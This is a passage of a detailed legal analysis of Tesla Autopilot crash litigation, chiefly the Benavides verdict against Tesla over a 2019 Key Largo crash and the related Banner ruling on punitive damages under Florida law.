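In early 2019, George McGee bought a 2019 Tesla Model S, largely to help with a 100-mile commute from Boca Raton to the Florida Keys. The car had Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. McGee relied on both. Autopilot was on for 84% to 91% of his driving time, according to log data that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited in its June 2025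 order.

### The last seventy-five seconds

On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. Autopilot was on, and because the road was not a highway, the cruise control held the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control, as it would in an ordinary car, but Autosteer kept steering.

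Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ended ahead at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo survived with serious injuries.

The table puts together the times and distances in the Florida court's order, assuming a steady 62 mph.

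| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| about 72 | over a mile | McGee begins to override the cruise control |
| 66 | about 6,000 ft | A dashboard message tells him that the cruise control will not brake |
| 20, if not earlier | about 1,800 ft | From here on, the steering sensor detects his hands continuously |
| about 11 | about 1,000 ft | A driver looking ahead has a clear view of the junction |
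| about 4 | about 340 ft | The car detects the stop sign, 61 metres ahead of it |
| 1.65 | about 150 ft | Autopilot shuts itself off and displays an alert |

The court's order mentions no alert between the 66-second message and the one that came with the shutdown, but Tesla (2025), in a post-trial motion, counted four visual warnings and an audible one in the last 75 seconds. Both accounts can be right only if the audible alert came before the 66-second message, when the car was still about a mile from the junction. Either way, McGee heard nothing from the car in the last minute.

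The software had detected the stop sign, the line painted across the road, the end of the drivable surface, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The forward collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage, although both can work at up to 90 mph.

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He told the police he had dropped his phone, looked down and run the stop sign. He later accepted that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

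### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

Like Mara's car, the Model S estimated the driver's attention from the force of a hand on the steering wheel. After three warnings, it locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee collected 23 lockouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, calculated from the log that McGee got roughly one lockout per commute and one warning every ten miles.

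The lockout was easy to escape because it lasted only until the end of the "drive cycle", and McGee could start a new cycle by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On average he had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes. On his last drive he had already been through one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have locked him out again.

Tesla had recorded all this but had not given him extra training or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. The Florida court did not find that any employee had looked at his record before the crash, but the plaintiffs did not need that finding for their design claim.

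McGee's long record of inattention was less useful as evidence of what he was doing when he crashed. According to Tesla, he held the wheel with one hand while he felt for the phone with the other, so for at least 20 seconds the sensor did not detect that he was inattentive again.

Much of this evidence came from the car's log and its camera footage, which was marked with the objects the software had detected. The parties also fought over how Tesla handled the data after the crash. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had kept the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data, and at trial they called three witnesses solely on data handling. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody deleted or corrupted the relevant data. According to Tesla, the judge rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but still let the plaintiffs'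 lawyers argue in closing that its conduct showed "consciousness of guilt".

A company's handling of a log after a crash doesn't change the quality of the car's design. But jurors who suspect a cover-up may be more willing to find a defect, which is why Tesla asked for a new trial over this evidence.

### McGee's foot on the accelerator

Tesla's main factual defence was that McGee was pressing the accelerator. Tesla wrote that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" On this view, McGee had taken over the driving before the crash, and Autopilot was no longer a factor.

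Both sides accepted that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the accelerator 20% of the way down, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether he had temporarily disabled Autopilot's control of speed and the emergency brakes. The Florida court left that question to the jury.

The answer matters much more for the claim that the car should have braked than for the claims that Autopilot should not have been available on that road or to that driver. Without Autopilot, McGee could still have pressed the accelerator, but he would have had to steer as well. The override also raises a problem for Tesla, because the company had programmed a limit of 45 mph for this kind of road, yet its software kept steering after the driver had exceeded that limit by 17 mph.

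In other crashes, the pedal's position may be stronger evidence. Investigators of a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, found that the accelerator had been fully pressed. A driver who relies on the car to manage its speed has no obvious reason to floor the pedal, so the maker has a stronger argument that the driver had taken over, whether by mistake or on purpose. McGee's lighter pressure is consistent with wanting to go faster than 45 mph and leaving the rest of the driving to the car.

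### Autopilot on the wrong road

Tesla told owners in the manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. Card Sound Road has sharp curves, cross traffic, a toll booth, pedestrians and vehicles stopped at the roadside. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have worked there at all.

Moore thought Tesla could easily have arranged this. The car could already identify the class of road from its position, which is how it limited the speed to 45 mph, and the software already had an "unavailable" setting for Autosteer. Tesla already blocked Autosteer when the seat belt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off. The Florida court treated those blocks as a sign that Tesla did not rely on the driver's discretion alone.

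Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems and the plaintiffs' other main witness, added that Tesla had labelled barriers for its vision software only on or near highways. She concluded that Autopilot was effectively unable to detect some obstacles elsewhere. That is a doubtful explanation of this crash, since the software did detect the end of the road and the Tahoe. Her better evidence was a recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes. In 2017 it urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

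Tesla answered that almost no carmaker in 2019 used a geofence, a software boundary that restricts a feature to approved roads. It counted more than 70 models with driver assistance, of which only the Cadillac CT6 had a geofence. The CT6 used Super Cruise, a General Motors system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla argued that GM needed the geofence because its system was hands-free, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel and used cameras to follow lane markings. Tesla also argued that a geofence would have denied drivers a safety feature on roads that were not approved.

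Super Cruise shows that a geofence was feasible, and Tesla's expert conceded that Tesla could have confined Autopilot to its design domain. Whether it was unreasonable not to is a separate question. One model among seventy is weak evidence of what a careful maker did in 2019, and Tesla could fairly point to the others. But in Florida, following industry practice is evidence, but not proof, that a product is not defective. The distinction between hands-on and hands-off systems also helps Tesla less than it appears to, because McGee had a hand on the wheel and still missed the end of the road. The court decided that the jury should weigh the comparison.

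### A hand on the wheel and eyes on the floor

The plaintiffs' experts criticised the driver monitoring. Moore thought the lockout should last a week, and Cummings would have replaced the sensor with a camera that tracks the driver's face.

Tesla replied to Moore that nobody could know whether week-long lockouts would have kept McGee from using Autopilot on 25 April. It argued that each lockout would have changed what happened afterwards, including the "cadence" of later lockouts, so McGee might still have had Autopilot that night. The Florida court called this argument persuasive but let Moore testify, because an expert does not have to be certain.

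The argument is weaker than the court allowed. If McGee had gone on driving exactly as he did, he would not have had Autopilot at the junction. Either an earlier lockout would still have been running that night, or he would have set out with Autopilot, ignored the same chimes and lost it for a week before he got there. Autopilot could have stayed on only if he had changed his behaviour. Moore answered that a man so keen to get Autopilot back that he stopped at the roadside for it would have driven more attentively to keep it. The court accepted that the two possibilities supported each other.

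A longer lockout gives drivers a stronger reason to hold the wheel, but not necessarily to pay "more attention" to the road. McGee could keep the sensor from triggering a lockout with one hand on the wheel while he looked at the floor. Moore's proposal therefore depends partly on Cummings's.

Moore supported his view of deterrence with what he called an "empirical study", which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. The court agreed with Tesla that this was not a study, but let him rely on the conversations as professional experience. It added that Tesla had since adopted its own week-long suspension, and would be "hard-pressed" to argue that it had done so without considering any safety benefit. Cummings thought the suspension policy in Tesla's later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash.

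In arguing for a driver-facing camera, Cummings relied on the NTSB, which had investigated an earlier Autopilot crash and called steering force a "poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement. Tesla said that only four cars had such cameras at the time and that hand detection was the best practice for hands-on systems. Those four cars show that a camera was feasible in 2019, though not that every maker needed one. Before the trial, Tesla had also argued that the timing of its hands-off alerts could not matter, since McGee's hands were on the wheel. The court answered that a driver who holds the wheel without being engaged "is precisely the problem".

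### The brakes and the alarm

Tesla had the better evidence on braking. It said it had designed the emergency brakes and collision warning to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of one parked beyond a junction. A car that braked for everything it detected might brake for phantom threats and be hit from behind. Tesla said the detections themselves came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and had no connection to the brakes.

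Tesla said that tests by its expert, Ryan Harrington, showed that none of the best cars of 2019 could have avoided the crash. Harrington tested a 2019 Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. In daylight, the cars approached the back of a target vehicle in their own lane at 25 mph. The Florida court excluded those tests as too unlike the crash. It admitted two sets of night-time tests, in which cars approached the side of a target at about 60 mph. For the last set, Harrington put a black 2010 Tahoe behind copies of the road signs and a light that flashed in time with the one on Card Sound Road. He had switched off the test cars' driver assistance, but whether that made the tests unfair depended on what McGee had overridden, which the jury had yet to decide.

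The plaintiffs' experts could offer little against this. Moore never gave a firm opinion that the emergency brakes should have engaged, and he thought the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the speed were among the likely reasons they had not. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or the brakes had failed independently.

The claim survived because of the consumer-expectations test, under which a plaintiff in Florida does not have to propose an alternative design. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that the car would brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and would probably do so better with Autopilot on than off. A buyer who believed this might well have expected the car to stop for a Tahoe. McGee said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car, but his own reasons are not decisive because the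 test concerns an ordinary consumer.

Tesla objected that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to do what no car could do. This assumes that buyers know the limits of the technology, which is less likely when a company exaggerates what its cars can do. Tesla also relied on a Florida statute under which the jury "shall consider" the state of the art at the time of manufacture. That wording does not obviously require jurors to find for the maker whenever its product was as good as any other.

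An alarm would have been less technically demanding than automatic braking, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a false stop. Moore said that an audible warning, once the car had detected the obstacles, would have given McGee time to avoid the crash or at least slow down considerably. The distances roughly support him. The car detected the stop sign from 61 metres away, when it was about 340 feet from the Tahoe according to Harrington's reconstruction of the scene. On a dry road, a driver who reacted in a second and a half would need a little over 300 feet to stop from 62 mph. McGee had his head down and might have taken a second longer, in which case he would have hit the Tahoe at about 40 mph, an impact Benavides Leon might or might not have survived.

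### The manual nobody opened

Tesla had warned in the manual that the cruise control might not brake for some stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph, and that a driver who depended on it to avoid a collision risked serious injury or death. This was close to what happened, but McGee never read the warning, so the plaintiffs had to argue that Tesla was to blame for his not reading it. They said Tesla had supplied the manual only in electronic form, on the car's touchscreen, where it was hard to reach. The Florida court let the jury decide the question, since a warning can be defective because of where the maker puts it.

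After the trial, Tesla replied with the good point that McGee had testified that he never read the printed manuals of his other cars either. If that is true, the touchscreen was not what kept him from reading the Tesla's. He had also testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the warnings. The plaintiffs used this to argue that the wording was inadequate, but it also suggests that the same words on paper would have made no difference.

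McGee's beliefs about the car helped the plaintiffs more. He knew that he had to watch the road and that the car would not stop at stop signs, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and would not hit a parked car. The court found these beliefs compatible, reasoning that a ship's captain is responsible for the voyage but may still expect the first mate to be able to take over. McGee could therefore have known that he had to pay attention without knowing how little the car would do if he didn't.

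He was not alone in this. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. That is a small share, but these drivers are the most likely to look away.

Cummings argued that Tesla should also have trained its customers. She noted that McGee had received no training and that, according to Tesla's own experts, drivers learned mainly by trial and error. The court admitted her opinion but excluded a similar one from Moore, who had not explained what McGee should have learned or how it would have helped. It also excluded Moore's opinion that selling "beta" software was a defect, because he never said what Tesla meant by the word or why such software was more dangerous.

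### Whether McGee would have crashed anyway

Tesla could answer every theory by arguing that McGee might have hit the Tahoe in any car, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded points that support this argument. Moore agreed that people used phones at the wheel long before Autopilot, that drivers without it also run the stop sign on Card Sound Road, and that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without it. Cummings agreed that no specific study showed Autopilot users reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers. She also called it "speculative" to say whether McGee would have been using his phone without Autopilot.

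The Florida court did not consider these concessions decisive. The issue was what would probably have happened, so the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other way the crash might have occurred. The possibility that McGee would have crashed anyway favoured Tesla, but it did not settle that issue, and neither did the possibility that a chime would have saved everyone.

Moore reasoned from the log that McGee was often inattentive with Autopilot on. Without Autopilot, Moore argued, McGee would have had to steer or risk leaving his lane, so he would probably have been watching the road as he approached the junction. The court accepted this as a reasonable inference. At that stage it was deciding only whether a jury could find for the plaintiffs, and it had to draw such inferences in their favour.

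McGee's admission that he caused the crash did not settle the matter either, because an injury can have more than one proximate cause. The experts had agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. But McGee had accepted responsibility only for his own part and also blamed the car, and the court gave weight to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

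McGee's phone use and his long look at the floor were separate mistakes. Nobody could show that Autopilot made him use his phone or drop it, but the long look is harder to imagine in an ordinary car. He had a clear view of the junction for about eleven seconds and missed a stop sign, a flashing light and the end of the road. People steering by hand seldom look down for long, because the car begins to drift. Autopilot removed that reminder to look up and may also have made him feel safe without it.

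This is the plaintiffs' best argument on causation, and it relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Moore had detailed records of McGee's inattention with Autopilot but no equivalent for his manual driving. Cummings went further and described what McGee must have been thinking ("My car's got it"), though McGee had not testified to that. A juror could reasonably have found the inference convincing, and another could have thought that a man who speeds in the dark while reaching for a phone would do so in any car.

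### A third of the fault

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who was not a party at the trial. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's family at about $59 million.

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
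| Together | $129 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

Each party at fault pays only its own share, so Tesla owes about $42.6 million in compensation to two victims who had done nothing wrong. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The jurors heard three theories of design defect and one of failure to warn, and Tesla says there is no way to determine which they accepted. They may have thought that Autopilot should not have worked on Card Sound Road, that McGee should have lost access to it after 23 lockouts, or that the car should have sounded an alarm. The verdict is therefore only weak support for applying any one of these as a rule to other carmakers.

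It also creates a risk for the plaintiffs. Tesla argued that if the evidence was insufficient on even one of the four theories, the whole verdict must be overturned, because the jury might have relied on that theory. If the appeals court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose the verdict over one weak theory even if another is strong. The theory about brakes and alarms looks the weakest, because the plaintiffs' experts could say little about why the systems stayed inactive.

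### The appeal

After the trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026, the case went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. An appeals court generally reviews a challenge to the evidence only if the losing party first raised it before the trial judge, as Tesla had done at length in its August 2025 motion.

Tesla first challenged the experts, Moore and Cummings, because the design claims would fail without them. It called their opinions speculation and cited a 2023 note to the federal rule on expert evidence, under which judges may not excuse a faulty method by calling it a question of weight for the jury. This could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs because the trial judge had more than once treated Tesla's objections as questions of weight, including those about the cadence of the lockouts and the comparison with Super Cruise. The plaintiffs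 can answer that she also examined the experts' methods and excluded two of Moore's opinions.

On causation, Tesla relied on *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft*, a 1980 Fifth Circuit decision under Florida law about a plane crash. The pilot had been careless in his pre-flight check, and the court held that the plane's design did not cause the crash. The Fifth Circuit used to cover Florida, and the Eleventh Circuit treats its decisions from that period as binding. Tesla cited another Florida case for the principle that a manufacturer is not liable merely because its product gave somebody "the opportunity to be careless".

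This case raises the same issue of inducement as the phone cases. *Kroon* helps Tesla a great deal if Autopilot merely gave McGee the chance to look down. But the Florida court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the design did more, by making him complacent and so encouraging him to look down. Much of the causation argument therefore depends on whether the appeals judges regard automation complacency as a danger the product creates or a weakness the driver brings to it.

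Tesla also objected to how the trial was conducted. It said the plaintiffs' lawyers had used Musk's predictions about future self-driving cars, though the judge had allowed only his statements about Autopilot generally. It also said jurors should not have heard about other crashes unlike McGee's. In the alternative, Tesla asked for a new trial on the division of fault, arguing that McGee's share should have been much closer to 100%.

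Tesla's underlying argument was that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that makers will stop adding such features if they have to pay for the harm those drivers cause. This has some force for emergency braking, because no better system existed in 2019 that a maker could have installed to avoid liability. It has less force for the other theories, because a maker can limit driver assistance to highways, or suspend it for drivers who repeatedly ignore the chimes, and still sell it to everyone else.

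On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the electric-car site Electrek. They mainly argued that excessive punitive awards hold back useful innovation. That is a reason to cut the $200 million, but it does not bear on whether McGee's car was defective.

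## Banner v. Tesla: punishing a maker for what it knew about drivers

Eight weeks before McGee's crash, another Florida driver died in a Tesla with Autopilot on. His widow tried to add a claim for punitive damages to her suit for compensation, arguing that Tesla had long known how such a crash could happen, but a Florida appeals court did not allow it. Tesla now cites that decision as one of its main arguments against the $200 million in punitive damages in *Benavides*, more than four-fifths of what it owes in that case.

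### Ten seconds on US 441

Before dawn on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner was driving to work through Delray Beach in a 2018 Model 3. A truck rolled past a stop sign and began to cross the highway in front of him at about 11 mph. Banner's car hit the side of the trailer at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him. The truck driver felt a push against his trailer, saw no car, and reported a hit-and-run.

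The federal crash report, NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Banner switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel. It gave no alert, because at 69 mph the first one would come only after about 25 seconds without detected hands, long enough to travel nearly half a mile. The collision warning and emergency brakes did not respond either, and Tesla told investigators it had not designed them for crossing traffic.

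Banner was not using his phone, and his wife described him as vigilant when he drove with Autopilot. The investigators reported no history of lockouts like McGee's. A case for punishing Tesla over his death therefore had to rest on what the company knew about drivers and Autopilot in general.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Banner's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". It also found that Tesla contributed by designing Autopilot in a way that let drivers disengage from driving and by not confining it to suitable roads. That part of US 441 had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. But the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its crash reports from evidence in damages suits.

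### What Florida requires before a jury can punish

A Florida plaintiff cannot simply ask for punitive damages in the first complaint. Under the statute, which Hickey Law Firm's *Tesla's Knowledge of Defective Autopilot System Could Mean Punitive Damages* reproduces, the plaintiff must first show the judge evidence that provides "a reasonable basis" for recovering them. At trial the jury then needs clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" that applies to a defect. According to Tesla's post-trial motion in *Benavides*, that evidence must prove one of two things:

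- intentional misconduct, meaning that the company knew its conduct was wrong and injury highly probable, and went ahead anyway;
- gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's lives, safety or rights.

Florida's courts read the second option strictly. In 1986 the state's supreme court threw out a $3 million punitive award against Chrysler over a fuel tank that exploded in a rear-end collision, killing a passenger. The court said punitive damages require a carmaker to have shown a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

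### Joshua Brown's death as notice

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, Joshua Brown's Tesla, with Autopilot on, also drove under a trailer that was crossing the road. The NTSB concluded, much as it later did about Banner, that the truck driver failed to yield, Brown relied too much on the automation, and Autopilot's design allowed him to stay disengaged from driving for a long time.

This crash led to the NTSB's 2017 recommendation to confine such systems to suitable roads. The agency also asked the same six makers for better ways to sense whether a driver was engaged. Only Tesla never formally replied, though it sent investigators a diagram of changes it had made after Brown's death, including more frequent hands-off alerts and the lockout.

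Banner's estate argued that Tesla was on notice after Brown's death, because it had learned that drivers become complacent and exactly how that could kill one of them. The estate cited eight similar incidents in all, along with government warnings and public statements by Elon Musk. It also argued that Tesla had misled buyers to gain market share and avoid bankruptcy.

In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, allowed the claim for punitive damages. According to Insurance Journal, he found that one could reasonably conclude that Tesla, through Musk and its engineers, was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic. He called the two crashes "eerily similar". In LexBlog's summary of the ruling, the evidence suggested that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads despite knowing it was defective, had exaggerated its abilities, and had made no effort to correct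 it after a similar crash. Smith, quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023), expected a public trial with evidence that could be "pretty awkward for Tesla and its CEO".

The finding that Tesla made no effort is the most doubtful, since the company had introduced the lockout within months of Brown's death. But the lockout responded to drivers taking their hands off the wheel and did not help the car detect trucks. It was also a weak remedy for inattention if a driver at highway speed could still let go of the wheel for 25 seconds before the first alert.

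### The appeals court's reversal

In February 2025 three appeals judges unanimously reversed Scott's ruling. Writing for the court in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) took the manslaughter standard from the Chrysler case and applied the wording of Florida's jury instruction on manslaughter. Under that wording, the estate had to show that Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that its driver-assistance features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". The court held that the estate had not shown this.

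Kuntz gave three reasons. First, Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with all industry and regulatory standards. Second, Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Before first using Autosteer, Banner had to accept a notice that the feature was for highways with a centre divider and no cross traffic. Third, Tesla could not be legally at fault for leaving out features that it had never advertised and that nobody had yet developed.

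The decision removed the claim for punitive damages and sent the case back to the trial court, where the estate still had its claims for compensation. It did not settle whether Autopilot was defective.

Scott had focused on whether Tesla knew of the danger, and Kuntz on whether the danger was great enough and the company's response poor enough to resemble a crime. Kuntz did not discuss Brown's crash or the other incidents in the analysis, so it is unclear how many deaths would have been enough. The point about non-existent technology may be a good answer to the complaint that the car did not brake for a crossing truck. It is a weaker answer to two other things Scott relied on, Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to limited-access highways and its use of a steering sensor instead of a camera. The evidence in *Benavides* showed that geofences and driver-facing cameras both existed in 2019,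 though in very few cars.

The word "likely" is hard to apply to a product that many people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature causes one extra death per 100 million miles, and that 100,000 drivers each use it for 10,000 miles a year. The maker can expect about ten deaths a year, but the chance that a particular driver's use will cause one that year is only 1 in 10,000. If "likely" refers to all the drivers together, the makers of most popular cars could face punitive damages, but if it refers to one driver, almost none could. Kuntz did not say which he meant, but he repeated an older remark that Florida had "all but eliminated" punitive damages in product cases and said the remark was largely true today, which suggests something closer to the second reading.

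### Why the *Benavides* jury could punish Tesla

The *Benavides* jury reached its verdict less than six months later. By Tesla's account, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, had by then ruled out much of what the plaintiffs wanted to use for punitive damages. They could not rely on the NTSB's conclusions about an earlier crash, on Musk's statements, or on how Tesla handled the data after McGee's crash. (In October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over that data, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, but the ruling that it had no bearing on punishment came first.)

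That left how Tesla developed Autopilot and how it responded to other crashes. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew of dozens of similar accidents and had not studied whether drivers would comply with the system's demands or how quickly they could react. Bloom told the jurors to treat the earlier crashes only as evidence that Tesla knew about them, and not to infer that a defect had caused them.

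Tesla answered that its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on the wrong roads, and had responded by testing the system and adding warnings and the lockout. This evidence helps Tesla argue against punitive damages, but it also supports the defect claim, because the legal tests for a design defect cover foreseeable misuse and Tesla was saying that it had foreseen this misuse. In her June 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Bloom had supported the defect claim with evidence that drivers were likely to trust Autopilot in situations that Tesla knew it would probably not handle.

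Punitive damages require more than proof that Tesla knew drivers would get around the lockout and that a reasonable company would have made it stricter. If jurors found both but also believed Tesla had made an honest attempt to stop those drivers, Tesla would owe compensation but no punitive damages. To award the $200 million, jurors had to be clearly convinced that Tesla's response to the danger was so poor that it amounted to conscious disregard or indifference.

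Bloom let the award stand in February 2026. According to Electrek, she held that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. She had already distinguished *Banner* in her June 2025 order, in passages that Tesla quotes. She wrote that *Banner* concerned permission to add a claim, and that its record seemed to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers, that other makers had avoided them, and that Tesla could have fixed the defect.

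### *Banner* on appeal

Tesla replies that the difference in timing helps it, because if the estate's evidence was too weak even to add a punitive claim, similar evidence cannot meet the higher standard at trial. Tesla also points out that the estate had completed discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence, before it asked to add the claim. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, adds that federal courts applying Florida law must follow the state's appeals courts unless there is persuasive reason to think Florida's supreme court would disagree.

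The two cases do look alike in what Tesla knew, and Scott's "acutely aware" finding makes it hard to say that the *Banner* record contained nothing on that point. The plaintiffs have a better argument about what other makers had done, since the Cadillac CT6's geofence directly counters the claim that the technology did not exist. The victims also differ, because Kuntz relied on warnings Tesla had given Banner himself, and nobody had warned Benavides Leon or Angulo.

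The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, asks the appeals court to go further and rule out punitive damages whenever the maker complied with industry standards, it took steps to reduce the risk, or a third party was mainly responsible for the injury.

The last of these would protect makers in most crashes like McGee's, because juries will usually put most of the blame on a driver who wasn't looking. The foundation adds that courts have refused to make companies guarantors against reckless drivers, and cites *Meador*, the texting case. But *Meador* was about whether Apple had legally caused the crash, and the *Benavides* jury had already found that Autopilot's defects contributed to McGee's. The condition about taking steps would protect a maker that had taken any precautions, even feeble ones.

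Compliance with standards has the most support in Florida law. The state's supreme court relied on compliance when it threw out the award against Chrysler, whose car had met a federal performance standard in a compliance test. Federal regulators had no equivalent check on whether driver assistance was limited to suitable roads. After Brown's death the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one, and NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so. Compliance is weaker evidence when few standards apply. In one of the foundation's own authorities, compliance counts as evidence against punitive damages but may not be decisive alone.

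### Three times what?

The parties also dispute how large any punitive damages can be. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant", and according to Tesla the plaintiffs gave up trying to prove that a higher cap applied. Tesla applies the cap to its own 33% share of the compensatory damages, $42.57 million, while the plaintiffs apply it to the victims' full losses of $129 million. The punitive award is 4.7 times the first figure and 1.55 times the second, so it exceeds the three-times cap only under Tesla's reading.

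| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the full losses (cap of $387 million) | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages allowed | $0 | $42.6 million |

According to the Chamber of Commerce, Bloom used the full losses to calculate the cap. Tesla's reading fits the wording better, since the judgment awarded the victims only Tesla's share. Tesla also cites *Coates*, a 2023 tobacco case in which the jury found losses of $300,000 and put half the fault on the company. The Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the remaining $150,000. The Washington Legal Foundation thinks this "effectively forecloses" the plaintiffs' position, but Tesla more carefully says the court did not expressly decide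 how to read the cap.

Tesla argues that the full losses are the wrong base for the cap. It gives the example of a company 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss, which would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla's own method also has an odd result, because the cap falls as the driver's share of the fault rises. A maker accused of ignoring its most reckless drivers would therefore have the lowest cap in the cases those drivers caused. If the jury had put 90% of the fault on McGee, it could have awarded at most $38.7 million in punitive damages.

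The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution separately forbids grossly excessive punitive awards. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for comparable conduct. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that when compensation is already substantial, the limit may be a punitive award "perhaps only equal" to it. Tesla therefore asks for the punitive award to be cut to $42.57 million. Because the Court said "perhaps", this is not a fixed rule, but several federal appeals courts have cut punitive awards to a one-to-one ratio. If the plaintiffs can use the full losses here too, the ratio is 1.55 to 1, which looks far less extreme.

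Tesla compares the award with the maximum federal civil penalty of $21,000 per vehicle. The award is more than 9,500 times that amount. Tesla counts only McGee's car because a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. But a design decision covers a whole product line, and the Chamber of Commerce notes that the maximum for a related series of violations is $105 million, which is more than half the award.

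Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). If the verdict on liability survives, Tesla will pay less than that only if the appeals court strikes nearly all of the punitive damages.

### Whether one driver's record should count for more

According to Tesla, the punitive case in *Benavides* centred on the development of Autopilot and on other people's crashes, as the *Banner* estate's case did. McGee's 23 lockouts were important evidence of a defect, and perhaps should also have been the best reason to punish Tesla. Kuntz excused Tesla partly because it had warned Banner. That excuse is much weaker in McGee's case, because his car had recorded him ignoring warnings for three months. Suspending McGee's access also would not have affected careful drivers.

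But a bad record does not make death "likely" in the single-driver sense. If McGee was ten times as dangerous as the average driver in the invented example, the yearly chance of a death was still only 1 in 1,000. Conscious disregard also requires that someone knew of the danger. Bloom's order contains no finding that any employee looked at McGee's record before the crash, whereas people at Tesla certainly knew about Brown. What Tesla knew about drivers in general is therefore better evidence of its state of mind than McGee's record, though his record is better evidence of what was wrong with the lockout.

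An individual record should count for more once someone with the power to act has seen it. If an employee had flagged McGee's lockouts and a manager had left Autopilot on to keep a customer happy, that would support punishment more strongly than any evidence in *Banner*. A report to executives that thousands of drivers were getting Autopilot back within minutes of a lockout might be stronger evidence still, because it would show they knew a main safeguard was failing.

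## Huang, Hsu, Lee and Mendoza v. Tesla: when the victims were in the car

The victims in *Benavides* were standing by the road and had done nothing wrong. That is unusual, because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. When a driver or a driver's family sues, the maker can use the driver's inattention against them. Drivers, passengers and their families brought four such cases against Tesla in California, and Tesla settled two and won the other two.

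### Walter Huang's last six seconds

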